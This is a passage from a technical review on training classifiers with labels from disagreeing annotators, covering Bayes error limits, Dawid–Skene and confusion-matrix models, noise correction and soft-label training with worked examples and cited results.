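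The 33 per cent depends on the classifier as well as on GoEmotions, because the classifier's error is in the denominator. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that Inoshita gave eight examples of the task, the error was 0.526 and the cautious estimate of the irreducible share was only 0.285. The gap between the cautious estimate and the one from the shared prior was also large on other tasks. For offensiveness classification, the two estimates were 0.41 and 0.64, and for irony classification they were 0.36 and 0.67.

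More labels per text narrow the gap between the plug-in and NSB limits. It was about 0.10 for GoEmotions with four classes and 0.05 for BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset, which has about 8.5 annotators per text.

### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Many researchers use a simpler limit, which is how often annotators agree with one another, and assume that no model can do better. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. For *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen searched for the origin of this idea with help from a professional literature search service. They found many statements of it but no source that established it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that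 had exceeded the agreement between annotators. Because they were looking for counterexamples, these papers don't show how often systems exceed that agreement.

Even in theory, a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on an input with probability Σ p(y|x)², while a model that always gives the most probable label agrees with a random annotator with probability max p(y|x). The first probability can't exceed the second, because it is an average of the class probabilities and the second is their maximum. On scan B, two doctors agree 68 per cent of the time, but a model that predicts "disease" agrees with a doctor 80 per cent of the time. Over the four scans, the figures are 84 and 90 per cent. The limit on a model's accuracy is therefore 90 per cent, which is 1 minus the Bayes error, rather than 84 per cent.

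*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed this with simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled inputs at random, with a probability that depended on a single number. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training examples, and both labelled the 100 test examples. The annotators had a kappa of 0.16 with each other. A simple model trained on their labels had a higher average kappa with each annotator, about 0.35, because it learned the underlying tendency without the random variation.

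They then varied the conditions. When one annotator said yes more readily than the other, the model's advantage grew, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The advantage shrank when the annotators used information that the model didn't have. The model still did better in 46 of the 54 combinations, and in seven of the eight exceptions they had made the model's answers partly random. They chose the combinations partly to produce both outcomes, so 46 out of 54 doesn't estimate how often real models exceed agreement. Many real models have fallen short of it, which may be why agreement seemed to be an upper limit.

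A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other without being closer to the truth, because it also learns the errors that most of them share, like the dermatologists' errors on the difficult skin lesions. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy on pooled human labels can give a lower bound on accuracy against an unseen truth. This holds only under conditions that limit such shared errors.

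Even a correctly calculated Bayes error applies only to one group of annotators. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that exceeded the usual agreement between experts on TUAB, a collection of EEG recordings labelled normal or abnormal. A single team had labelled the recordings, so a model could learn that team's habits. On a related collection with more varied labels, the models only approached the upper end of the 82 to 88 per cent agreement reported for experts.

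The limit also depends on the evidence available to the model. A model given a patient's biopsy can predict the diagnosis better than any model given only a photograph, because the photograph's Bayes error limits only predictions made from the photograph alone. Information about the annotator can help in the same way. The Bayes error of 0.1 for the four scans assumes that the model isn't given the identity of the doctor reading the scan. If it were, and each of the five doctors always gave the same verdict on the same scan, the model could predict every vote and the limit would be zero.

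## Modelling each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives every doctor the same weight. If a dataset records which doctor gave which label, researchers can estimate how reliable each doctor is and weight the votes accordingly. Most of these methods take the traditional view that every input has one true label, which nobody recorded, and that disagreement is error.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model in 1979. In it, π(k) is the share of inputs whose true class is k. Each annotator r has a confusion matrix, whose entry A_r(j|k) is the probability that r reports class j when the true class is k. The model also assumes that, given the true class, annotators err independently of one another. If R annotators give an input the labels y₁ to y_R, the probability that its true class is k is then

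p(k | labels) ∝ π(k) × A₁(y₁|k) × … × A_R(y_R|k)

where ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand. One doctor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says "disease", and two doctors, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, say "healthy". If the patient has the disease, these three answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the patient is healthy, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds of disease are 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so its probability is 0.8, and the model's answer is "disease" even though most of the doctors said "healthy". It would take six of the weaker doctors saying "healthy" to outweigh the better one.

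Nobody knows these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximisation (EM), which usually starts from the vote shares and alternates between two steps:

- **Expectation:** Treat the current confusion matrices and class shares as correct, and use the formula above to calculate the probability of each true class for every input.
- **Maximisation:** Treat those probabilities as correct and re-estimate everything else. The new π(k) is the average probability of class k. The new A_r(j|k) is the total probability of class k over the inputs that r labelled j, divided by its total over all the inputs that r labelled.

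Each round either raises the likelihood of the observed labels under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can converge to a solution that is not the best one.

The annotators' agreement with one another makes it possible to estimate accuracy without the truth. In the example, the better doctor agrees with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of scans, and the two weaker doctors agree with each other on 52 per cent. For each pair, let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If a doctor's accuracy a is the same for both classes, c is the product of the two doctors' values of 2a − 1. For the better doctor, therefore,

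(2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

and a is 0.9. The negative square root gives 0.1, with the other two doctors at 0.4. The agreement rates fit this solution equally well, so one has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong. Two doctors would not be enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the doctors' errors are not independent. If the third doctor copies the second, those two agree on every scan, and the same formula gives them both an accuracy of 100 per cent and the better doctor 58 per cent. Real doctors rarely copy each other, but those who learned from the same teacher may make some of the same mistakes.

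### Adding a classifier

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the labels, not the scans. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues replaced the fixed share π(k) with a classifier's prediction for each input, and trained the classifier and estimated the annotators' error rates together. If the classifier gives the scan in the example a 0.2 probability of disease, its odds of 1 to 4 cancel the votes' odds of 4 to 1, and the combined probability is 0.5.

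*Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2012) describes much the same two steps. The expectation step combines the classifier's prediction with the labels. The maximisation step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities and updates the annotators' parameters. The model also lets each annotator's accuracy depend on the input, so someone can be reliable on sharp images and unreliable on blurred ones.

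A classifier also lets the model learn, in principle, from one label per scan, because similar scans can substitute for repeated readings. But if the classifier is a neural network, it needs another round of training at every maximisation step, which is slow.

### A separate output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues' network for grading retinal photographs had one shared body and 31 sets of outputs. Thirty sets each predicted the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last predicted the grades of all the other doctors. Training on a photograph updated only the sets of outputs for the doctors who had graded it.

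They then froze these outputs and learned how much weight to give each one. For each training image, they combined the outputs of the doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights so that the combination predicted the grades of those who had. The procedure does not need to estimate a hidden true grade. It gives more weight to doctors whose modelled opinions help to predict their colleagues' grades, so a mistake that most doctors share would not lower anyone's weight.

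The researchers tested the network on 3,547 images whose grades three retinal specialists had settled by discussion. Training on the doctors' average opinion gave an error of 23.83 per cent over five grades. Predicting each doctor separately and averaging the predictions equally reduced the error to 21.86 per cent, and averaging them with learned weights reduced it to 20.58 per cent. Weights that varied with the image did no better. Using an EM method to clean the labels before training gave an error of 23.74 per cent, almost the same as with no cleaning.

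### Confusion matrices in the training loss

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, avoided EM altogether. Their network outputs a list of probabilities p(x) for the true class. Multiplying this list by annotator r's confusion matrix A_r gives a prediction of what r will say. Training minimises

Σ cross-entropy(A_r p(x), label from r) + λ Σ trace(A_r)

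The first sum runs over all recorded labels and the second over the annotators. The trace of an annotator's matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the annotator's accuracies on each class. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the estimated accuracies down as far as the labels allow.

The labels alone don't determine the confusion matrices. Suppose an annotator is right 80 per cent of the time in both of two classes. The network could predict the truth perfectly, with an estimated accuracy of 0.8 for the annotator and a trace of 1.6. It could also reproduce the annotator's errors itself, with an estimated accuracy of 1 and a trace of 2. Or it could be right 87.5 per cent of the time, with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 and a trace of 1.8. All three solutions fit the labels equally well. An estimate of 0.7 is impossible, because the network would have to be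 right 125 per cent of the time. The correct solution therefore has the smallest possible trace.

The general proof is short. Let P be the confusion matrix of the network's own predictions, A the annotator's true matrix and Â the estimate. Matching the labels requires ÂP = A. Each true diagonal entry is then an average of the entries in one row of Â:

a_ii = Σ_j â_ij p_ji ≤ â_ii Σ_j p_ji = â_ii

The inequality holds if the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, meaning that the annotator is most likely to report a class when it is the true one. No estimate can then have a smaller trace than A, and the traces are equal only if P is the identity matrix, meaning that the network makes no errors. With several annotators, only the average of their matrices has to meet this condition. When P is the identity, each annotator's estimated matrix is correct, even if that annotator is usually wrong.

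Tanno and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with four simulated annotators, whose labels were correct 45 per cent of the time on average. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

| Method | Four labels per image | One label per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (on the majority label if there are four) | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| One confusion matrix for all annotators | 68.8% | 59.9% |
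| One matrix per annotator, trained with EM | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| One matrix per annotator, no trace penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| One matrix per annotator, with trace penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

The penalty adds only about one percentage point, although the theory requires it. The researchers suspect that deep networks resist label noise for reasons nobody has explained. Starting every matrix at the identity may also help. With four labels per image, however, the penalty roughly halved the error in the estimated matrices.

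They also used the method on 240,000 heart ultrasound images labelled by sonographers and two non-experts. The estimated matrices separated the sonographers from the non-experts and showed which views even experts confused. But the researchers treated labels as true only where the three most experienced sonographers agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest images to label.

### Repeated readings and missing labels

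*Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues, 2026) adapts this loss to repeated readings by the same people. In three separate sessions, two readers looked for five types of lesion in the same magnetic resonance scans of 131 patients. The network first predicts what both readers would agree on in every session. One matrix per reader turns this into a prediction of that reader's consistent opinion, and a further matrix per session turns that into a prediction of the individual reading. The model can therefore capture habits shared across one person's three readings, which it would miss if it treated them as readings by three unrelated annotators.

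The model did well on data from two other clinical trials with different patients. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random case with a lesion above a random case without one, was between 0.88 and 0.92 in one trial and between 0.92 and 0.99 in the other. But Jamaludin and colleagues counted only cases on which all readers agreed. For fatty lesions in the second trial, that left slightly under half of the graded regions. They also report no comparison with a network trained without the matrices, so the results don't show how much the matrices helped.

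In large datasets, each annotator often labels only a small part of the data. *SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) fills in the missing labels with predictions based on similar annotators, measuring the similarity of two annotators with Cohen's kappa. If an annotator has not labelled a video clip, the method averages the other annotators' predicted labels, weighted by their similarity to that annotator, and uses the result as a soft label. If the soft label has high enough confidence, the method adds its most likely class to the dataset as that annotator's label, then recalculates the similarities.

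The method aims to predict the label each annotator would give, so it does not need a single correct label for each input. The researchers tested it on 2,311 clips for which ten annotators had chosen emotions, with 79 per cent of the possible labels missing. Average accuracy in predicting an annotator's labels rose from 0.81–0.86 to 0.86–0.90, depending on the type of network.

Results on an older set of 5,207 clips raise doubts about the explanation. Three of its 13 annotators had labelled almost every clip, so few of their labels had to be filled in, yet their results improved most. One of them had missed only five clips, and accuracy for that annotator rose from 0.40 to 0.57 with the best type of network. Filling in five labels can't directly explain that increase. Recalculating similarity is also partly circular, because labels borrowed from similar annotators make the annotators look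 more alike.

*CrowdAttention* (Gil-Gonzalez, Cárdenas-Peña and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid storing a matrix for every annotator, which takes a lot of memory when there are many annotators and classes. The method weights each label by the probability that the network currently gives to that class, then trains the network on the weighted average of the labels.

The researchers call these weights the annotators' reliabilities, but the weights don't depend on who gave the label. Suppose the network gives a scan a 0.6 probability of disease, and one doctor says "disease" while two say "healthy". The weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the new target for disease is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, however accurate the lone doctor usually is. If the network fitted this target exactly and the method then recalculated it, the odds of disease would halve each time, and the scan would end up with its majority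 label. It can end up with a different label only because of what the network has learned from other scans.

The method still performed well on real labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene labels | CrowdAttention | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
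| Breast tissue, labelled by medical students | 72.7 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Breathiness of voices | 42.4 | 51.0 | 74.6 | 85.6 |
| LabelMe scenes | 77.8 | 77.1 | 82.2 | 89.1 |
| Music genres | 65.8 | 13.0 | 69.6 | 75.4 |

CrowdAttention also beat the other methods for multiple annotators on these four tasks, but not on two further voice tasks. On music, Dawid–Skene scored close to random guessing among ten genres, so estimating annotators' errors can work much worse than counting votes. Gil-Gonzalez and colleagues note that their method can't represent systematic confusions between classes, and that its weights are unreliable near class boundaries, where the network is often wrong.

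### What happens to ambiguous scans

The basic Dawid–Skene model assumes that each input has one true label, that an annotator's error rates are the same for all inputs in a class, and that annotators err independently of one another given the true label. Ambiguous scans can violate all three assumptions.

If the same doctor cast both dissenting votes on the four scans, on B and C, the EM steps starting from the majority labels give the other four doctors perfect matrices and the dissenter an accuracy of 50 per cent. Every scan then has a probability of disease of exactly 1 or 0, and further rounds change nothing. The model has explained the disagreement about B and C entirely by one doctor's errors. That might be correct, but the doctor might instead have a different threshold for two borderline scans, which the model can't represent.

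Collecting more votes makes the false certainty worse. Suppose doctors are right 80 per cent of the time on average, and 60 out of 100 see disease in a borderline scan. The Dawid–Skene odds are 4⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰, about a trillion to one in favour of disease. But if doctors were 80 per cent accurate on this scan and erred independently, such an even split would almost never happen. The odds don't reflect this, because the formula only compares the two classes with each other.

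The loss used by Tanno and colleagues gives a different answer because it treats annotators' labels as independent given the image, rather than given the true class. In effect, the true class is drawn again for every annotator. Matching a vote share of 0.6 requires 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6, so the network's probability of disease, p, is 2/3 however many doctors vote. The two models agree only if the image determines the true class.

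This loss can still mistake ambiguity for error. Suppose a dataset contains only scans like B and C, and every doctor is unsure about them, calling B diseased 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent of the time. The solution with the smallest trace makes the network certain about both scans and the doctors 80 per cent accurate, so it treats the conflicting votes as error. If we add scans like A and D, which the doctors always label correctly, an accuracy of 80 per cent no longer fits. The matrices must then be the identity, and the network has to output 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, which treats the same votes as ambiguity.

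Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of one correct label per input fails when images are truly ambiguous. They also point out that most disagreement arises on difficult cases, whereas their confusion matrices are the same for every image.

Differences in difficulty between inputs also make annotators' errors look dependent. Suppose two doctors are always right on the easy half of a set of scans and each wrong 40 per cent of the time on the hard half, so each is wrong on 20 per cent of scans overall. If their errors on the hard scans are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.4² = 8 per cent of all scans, twice the 0.2² = 4 per cent that independent errors at the average rate would produce.

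Confusion matrices that depend on the input can fix this. Gao, Sun and colleagues (*Learning from Multiple Annotator Noisy Labels via Sample-wise Label Fusion*, 2022) trained a network to output a set of matrices and annotator weights for each image. They tested it with three simulated annotators, each of whom mislabelled any image that was too similar to a particular "weakness" image. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with the mildest errors, accuracy was 53.8 per cent with majority labels, 58.5 per cent with Tanno and colleagues' method and 73.3 per cent with input-dependent matrices. Training on the true labels gave 74.3 per cent. On MNIST, Tanno and colleagues' method did slightly worse than majority labels, at 86.0 against 87.7 per cent, while input-dependent matrices reached 92.5 per cent.

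The advantage disappeared when the annotators' errors depended on the class instead of the individual image. The new method and the weighting by Guan and colleagues then both scored 88.3 per cent. All these annotators were artificial, because Gao and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset that identified its annotators.

More flexible matrices can't establish whether a single truth exists. If each scan has its own matrix, a vote share of 0.8 on scan B could mean that the patient certainly has the disease and doctors are 80 per cent accurate on this scan. It could equally mean that, given the scan, there is a 0.2 chance that the patient is healthy, and the doctors' labels reflect this faithfully. Which explanation the model learns then depends largely on the training penalty. Gao and colleagues' penalty favours solutions in which the recorded labels are reliable, while the trace penalty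 favours solutions in which they are unreliable. Such matrices also can't reveal a mistake that most annotators share, such as the dermatologists' mistake on the difficult skin lesions, unless other evidence contradicts the majority.

### When the noise matrix is known exactly

Researchers have often attributed the weak results of noise correction to badly estimated noise matrices. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the training procedure the exact matrix. The method was forward correction, which multiplies the network's prediction by the noise matrix before comparing it with the recorded label. Tanno and colleagues' loss uses the same step, but with an estimated matrix for each annotator instead of one known matrix for the noise as a whole.

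On noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the corrected network at first did better than an uncorrected one, but with longer training its accuracy fell until it was no better than the uncorrected network's. Tanno and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set, so their results would not show such a late fall.

The explanation depends on each input having only one label. Suppose a scan's only label is "disease" and annotators are right 80 per cent of the time. If the network gives disease a probability of p, the corrected loss is −log(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)). This loss is lowest at p = 1, so a flexible network memorises the recorded labels, including the errors, just as it would without the correction.

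With more uneven noise, the best-fitting prediction can be a class that no annotator recorded. In an example by Feng and colleagues, annotators label 45 per cent of birds and 40 per cent of dogs as "dog". A network that minimises the corrected loss on a single image labelled "dog" will predict "bird". In practice, training may stall at "dog", because the updates to the network's outputs become very small once it is nearly certain of the recorded label.

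The correction does help early in training. It reduces the influence of each recorded label, so the network can give weight to other plausible classes while it is still learning patterns that many images share. Feng and colleagues tried to preserve this stage by starting from features learned without labels and training on blends of pairs of images. With 90 per cent label noise on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 42.9 to 82.5 per cent. DivideMix, a method that picks out labels likely to be correct, reached 76.0 per cent. But DivideMix was better in all their comparisons with less noise and on Clothing1M, which has real label errors, although they describe their results as fully competitive with such methods.

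They also calculated how much information noise removes from each label. Imagine several hypotheses about the true label distribution of a scan. A label is informative to the extent that it helps to tell them apart. Let M be the correct hypothesis, Y the clean label and Yⁿ the noisy one. For a given scan,

I(M;Y) = I(M;Yⁿ) + I(M;Y|Yⁿ)

The last term is the information lost to noise, and it can't be negative. Suppose the patient certainly has the disease under one hypothesis and is certainly healthy under the other, and both hypotheses are equally likely. A clean label carries 1 bit of information about which hypothesis is correct, while a label that is right 80 per cent of the time carries 0.278 bits. If the hypotheses are instead that the probability of disease is 0.8 or 0.2, a clean label carries only 0.278 bits and a noisy one 0.096. Ambiguity and noise both reduce the information a label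 carries. Feng and colleagues state that any real noise causes a strict loss, but this holds only if the two hypotheses give different probabilities of disease for the scan. If the probabilities are the same, even a clean label carries no information about which hypothesis is correct.

Memorisation is a more specific cause of the collapse than this loss, which Feng and colleagues treat as the final explanation. The loss affects every method that learns from noisy labels, including those that did better, so it can't by itself explain why correction fails.

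Several labels per input help with both problems, because they supply more information and make individual errors harder to memorise. If a scan has five independent labels, each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority label is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single label. When the labels split three to two, the corrected loss is lowest when the network gives the majority class a probability of 2/3, rather than 1. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, the corrected network's accuracy rose steadily towards that of a network trained only on labels known to be correct, and its predicted probabilities were better calibrated.

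## Training on the whole distribution of labels

Methods that estimate annotators' errors usually aim to recover one true label per input. The alternative is to train the model to predict the distribution of labels. If 80 per cent of doctors would see disease in a scan, the model should output 0.8. This approach doesn't assume that each input has one true label, so it suits opinions about whether a post is offensive better than diagnoses that a biopsy can overturn.

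### Adding up votes or averaging them

Suppose an input has m votes, with a share pₖ of them for class k, and a model gives that class probability qₖ. Since mpₖ of the votes name class k, the cross-entropy summed over the individual votes is

Σᵢ −log q(yᵢ) = m × (−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ)

The bracket is the cross-entropy on the soft label made from the vote shares, so the two losses have the same gradient apart from the factor m. A classifier normally computes its probabilities from one score per class, and the gradient for the score of class k is m(qₖ − pₖ). For scan B, with four votes out of five for disease, the gradient for the disease score is 5(q − 0.8), so training on this scan stops changing the score once the model outputs 0.8.

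The factor m matters when inputs have different numbers of votes. The Jigsaw comments have between 3 and 4,936 annotators each, so adding up the votes would give the comment with the most annotators about 1,600 times the weight of one with the fewest. Averaging the votes within each comment gives every comment the same weight.

Replacing the votes with the majority label changes the target. The gradient for scan B becomes proportional to q − 1, which pushes the model towards certainty. In a large collection of similar scans, some will have a majority for "no disease", but the model still ends up too confident. With three readings per scan, 89.6 per cent of the majority labels would be "disease", and with five readings 94.2 per cent. A model that can't tell the scans apart would learn these figures instead of 80 per cent.

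### The first large test

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10H votes to test this kind of training (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are so small that people disagree about some of them. They trained eight types of image network on 9,000 pictures at a time, using either the vote shares or the usual hard labels. Because the votes cover CIFAR-10's test set, the researchers tested the networks on the 50,000 pictures normally used for training.

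Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. On a test set of less typical pictures, in which a zebra, for example, counted as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. Cross-entropy against the hard labels improved much more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the less typical ones. Networks trained on the votes were much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less so when they were right. They were also harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture.

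The theory suggests a small gain in accuracy and a large one in cross-entropy. The votes and the majority label usually give the same most probable class, so the votes mainly add information about how confident to be. But cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so any method of lowering confidence might have helped. Peterson and colleagues compared human votes with other kinds of soft label and concluded that the benefit came from the pattern of uncertainty in the human votes.

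### Later comparisons with majority labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, using three datasets with a lot of disagreement. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences for natural language inference, POPQUORN contains texts rated for politeness, and the third dataset is a sample of CIFAR-10H with extra weight on disputed pictures. They kept a large pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, with ten random seeds for each kind of label. In the table, divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the model's probabilities.

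| Dataset | Inputs | Votes per input | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | Divergence, majority label | Divergence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, disputed pictures | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32 per cent, but the reductions they list are 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20. Accuracy improved only on ChaosNLI. The models' uncertainty also followed the annotators' more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the predictions rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

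The reduction in divergence is expected, because soft-label training minimises that divergence, up to a constant. The experiment didn't include a model trained on majority labels and then made less confident, so it can't show how much of the gain came from learning which inputs people disagree about and how much came from lower confidence overall.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained an image network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten random seeds. They included two controls, label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures together with their labels. Neither control uses the votes on individual pictures beyond the majority label.

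| Training target | Cross-entropy against the votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% |
| Majority label with smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% |
| Vote shares | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| One vote drawn afresh for each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |

Smoothing achieved nearly half of the improvement in cross-entropy and mixup about four-fifths, so most of the benefit does not require extra votes. The vote shares still gave the best probabilities, apart from the sampled votes in the last row. Mixup had the highest accuracy, but its confidence was less reliable.

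### Sampled votes instead of soft labels

For the last row of the table, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether a model needs the vote shares. At the start of each pass through the data, they drew one vote per picture and trained on it as an ordinary hard label. If e is the list with a 1 for the drawn class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for that draw is q − e. The average of e over many draws is p, so the average gradient is q − p, the same as for the soft label.

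Sampling only adds variation around that average. It increases the expected squared length of the gradient by 1 − Σpₖ², the probability that two annotators drawn at random disagree. This probability is 0.32 for scan B and 0 for a scan on which all annotators agree, so sampling adds the most noise on disputed inputs.

With all the votes, sampling and soft labels performed equally well within the margin of error. The researchers then gave each picture only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes, resampled from the full set. They presented these votes as hard labels in three ways: in random draws, and in two fixed orders that used every vote before repeating any. All three had lower cross-entropy than soft labels at every number of votes. With ten votes, the cross-entropy was 0.579 for soft labels and 0.537 for the best of the three hard-label methods.

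This evidence is suggestive but weak. Each comparison used only five random seeds, too few for any of the 12 results to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Soft labels also scored 0.563 with 50 resampled votes and 0.510 with the original votes. The two sets of targets should be very similar, yet this difference is larger than any gap between the methods.

How often the labels changed had a clearer effect. Drawing new votes on every pass gave a cross-entropy of 0.503. Keeping the same draw for 5, 10 and 50 passes raised it to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. This fits the earlier results on memorisation, since a network has more time to memorise a label that stays the same. When each input has several votes, training on the vote shares or redrawing often works, but drawing one vote at the start and keeping it loses most of the benefit.

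### When soft labels do not help

Soft-label training doesn't always bring a model closer to its annotators. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained classifiers on GoEmotions with 28 separate classes and three to five annotators per text. They compared the models' predictions with the annotators' labels using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. Their three standard methods (a single classifier, one with random dropout of its inputs, and an ensemble of five) scored between 0.516 and 0.524 bits with majority labels and slightly worse, between 0.528 and 0.538, with soft labels.

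The likely reason is that the soft-label classifiers were not confident enough. When Inoshita and Ueno sharpened the classifiers' probabilities afterwards, the divergence fell to between 0.470 and 0.482 bits. The reference votes also come from so few people that even a perfect model of the wider group would diverge from them to some extent.

This adjustment also undermines the paper's main comparison. Inoshita and Ueno's proposed method averages 30 versions of the classifier, sampled during training to represent uncertainty about its weights. It scored 0.490 bits, better than all the unadjusted standard methods but worse than all three soft-label versions after sharpening. The same kind of adjustment worsened the proposed method's fit to the votes, to 0.528 bits, because it targeted majority labels and flattened the method's probabilities.

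### Prostate tissue and the pathologists' explanations

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, using Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 for increasingly aggressive tissue. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries and built a dataset of 1,015 tissue images. Three pathologists marked regions of each image and chose an explanation for each region, such as "poorly formed glands". Each explanation belongs to one Gleason pattern.

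The model assigns a class to every pixel. The researchers trained it on either the majority label of the three pathologists or a soft label that gives each class its share of their votes. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area where the prediction and the reference overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The study's main result is a Dice score of 0.713 for the new model, compared with 0.691 for a model trained directly on Gleason patterns. This difference reflects the effect of training on explanations and then adding up their probabilities within each pattern. Measuring the effect of soft labels requires a different comparison, between models trained on soft labels and majority labels with the same classes.

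Soft and majority labels performed about equally well when the models learned Gleason patterns directly, but soft labels did far better when the models learned explanations with a cross-entropy loss. With explanations, the average Dice score across Gleason patterns was 0.625 for soft labels and 0.168 for majority labels.

Disagreement explains part of this contrast. For Gleason patterns, at least two pathologists agreed on 97.5 per cent of the tissue pixels, so using the majority label lost little. For explanations, at least two agreed on only 86.4 per cent, and the majority-label models had to leave out the remaining pixels. Agreement on patterns may be high partly because the annotators worked within regions that already had a Gleason grade, although they could choose a different one.

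Majority voting also causes a problem when classes are later merged. Suppose 40 per cent of pathologists call a pixel benign, and 30 per cent choose each of two explanations that belong to pattern 4. The majority label is "benign", even though 60 per cent of the pathologists see pattern 4. Soft labels avoid this because one can add the probabilities of the merged classes after training. Much of the discarded tissue was like this. Where all three pathologists disagreed, one had marked the pixel as benign in 65 per cent of cases, and the other two had mostly chosen different explanations of the same pattern.

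Even so, 0.168 is so low that it may reflect a failed training run more than the usual drop in score from majority voting. With four classes, including benign tissue, a model that assigned every pixel to a class covering half the tissue would score 0.167. The result comes from three runs with one type of loss. It supports soft labels for classes that are numerous, rare and disputed, but the gap is unlikely to be the same size elsewhere.

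Soft labels did not make rare findings visible in the final output. Comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead tissue inside glands that matters for assessing risk, was rarely the majority label. The model gave it some probability but ranked it second or lower, so a map showing only the most likely class would leave it out.

### What vote shares leave out

A vote share does not show how many annotators voted. If every true share is equally plausible beforehand, an even split between two annotators leaves a 95 per cent range of 0.09 to 0.91 for the true share, while an even split among a hundred leaves a range of about 0.40 to 0.60. Ordinary soft-label training treats the two inputs identically. Counting each vote separately instead gives the input with a hundred votes 50 times the weight of the other, so the number of votes still affects training.

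A label that is a distribution over class probabilities would keep it too. But Gruber and colleagues point out that people can't naturally give such labels, so in practice someone has to infer them from votes.

Vote shares also don't record who gave which label. On the four scans, the dissenting votes on B and C could come from the same doctor or from two different ones. The soft labels are the same either way, but if both votes came from one doctor, that doctor disagrees with the others on half the scans.

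A model can have a separate output for each annotator, as in Guan and colleagues' network for retinal photographs. Averaging the outputs gives the label distribution, and comparing them shows who is likely to disagree. *Won't Predict via Disagreement* (2022), a blog post about this approach, suggests declining to make a prediction when the outputs disagree. However, each output needs enough labels from its annotator, and the model has no output for a doctor whose labels were not in its training data.

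### Sets of candidate distributions

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a set of candidate label distributions instead of choosing one. The set, called a credal set, contains one distribution for each annotator and all mixtures of them. The model learns to keep its error low on whichever candidate gives the highest error. That candidate is always a single annotator's distribution rather than a mixture, so training only has to check the annotators one by one.

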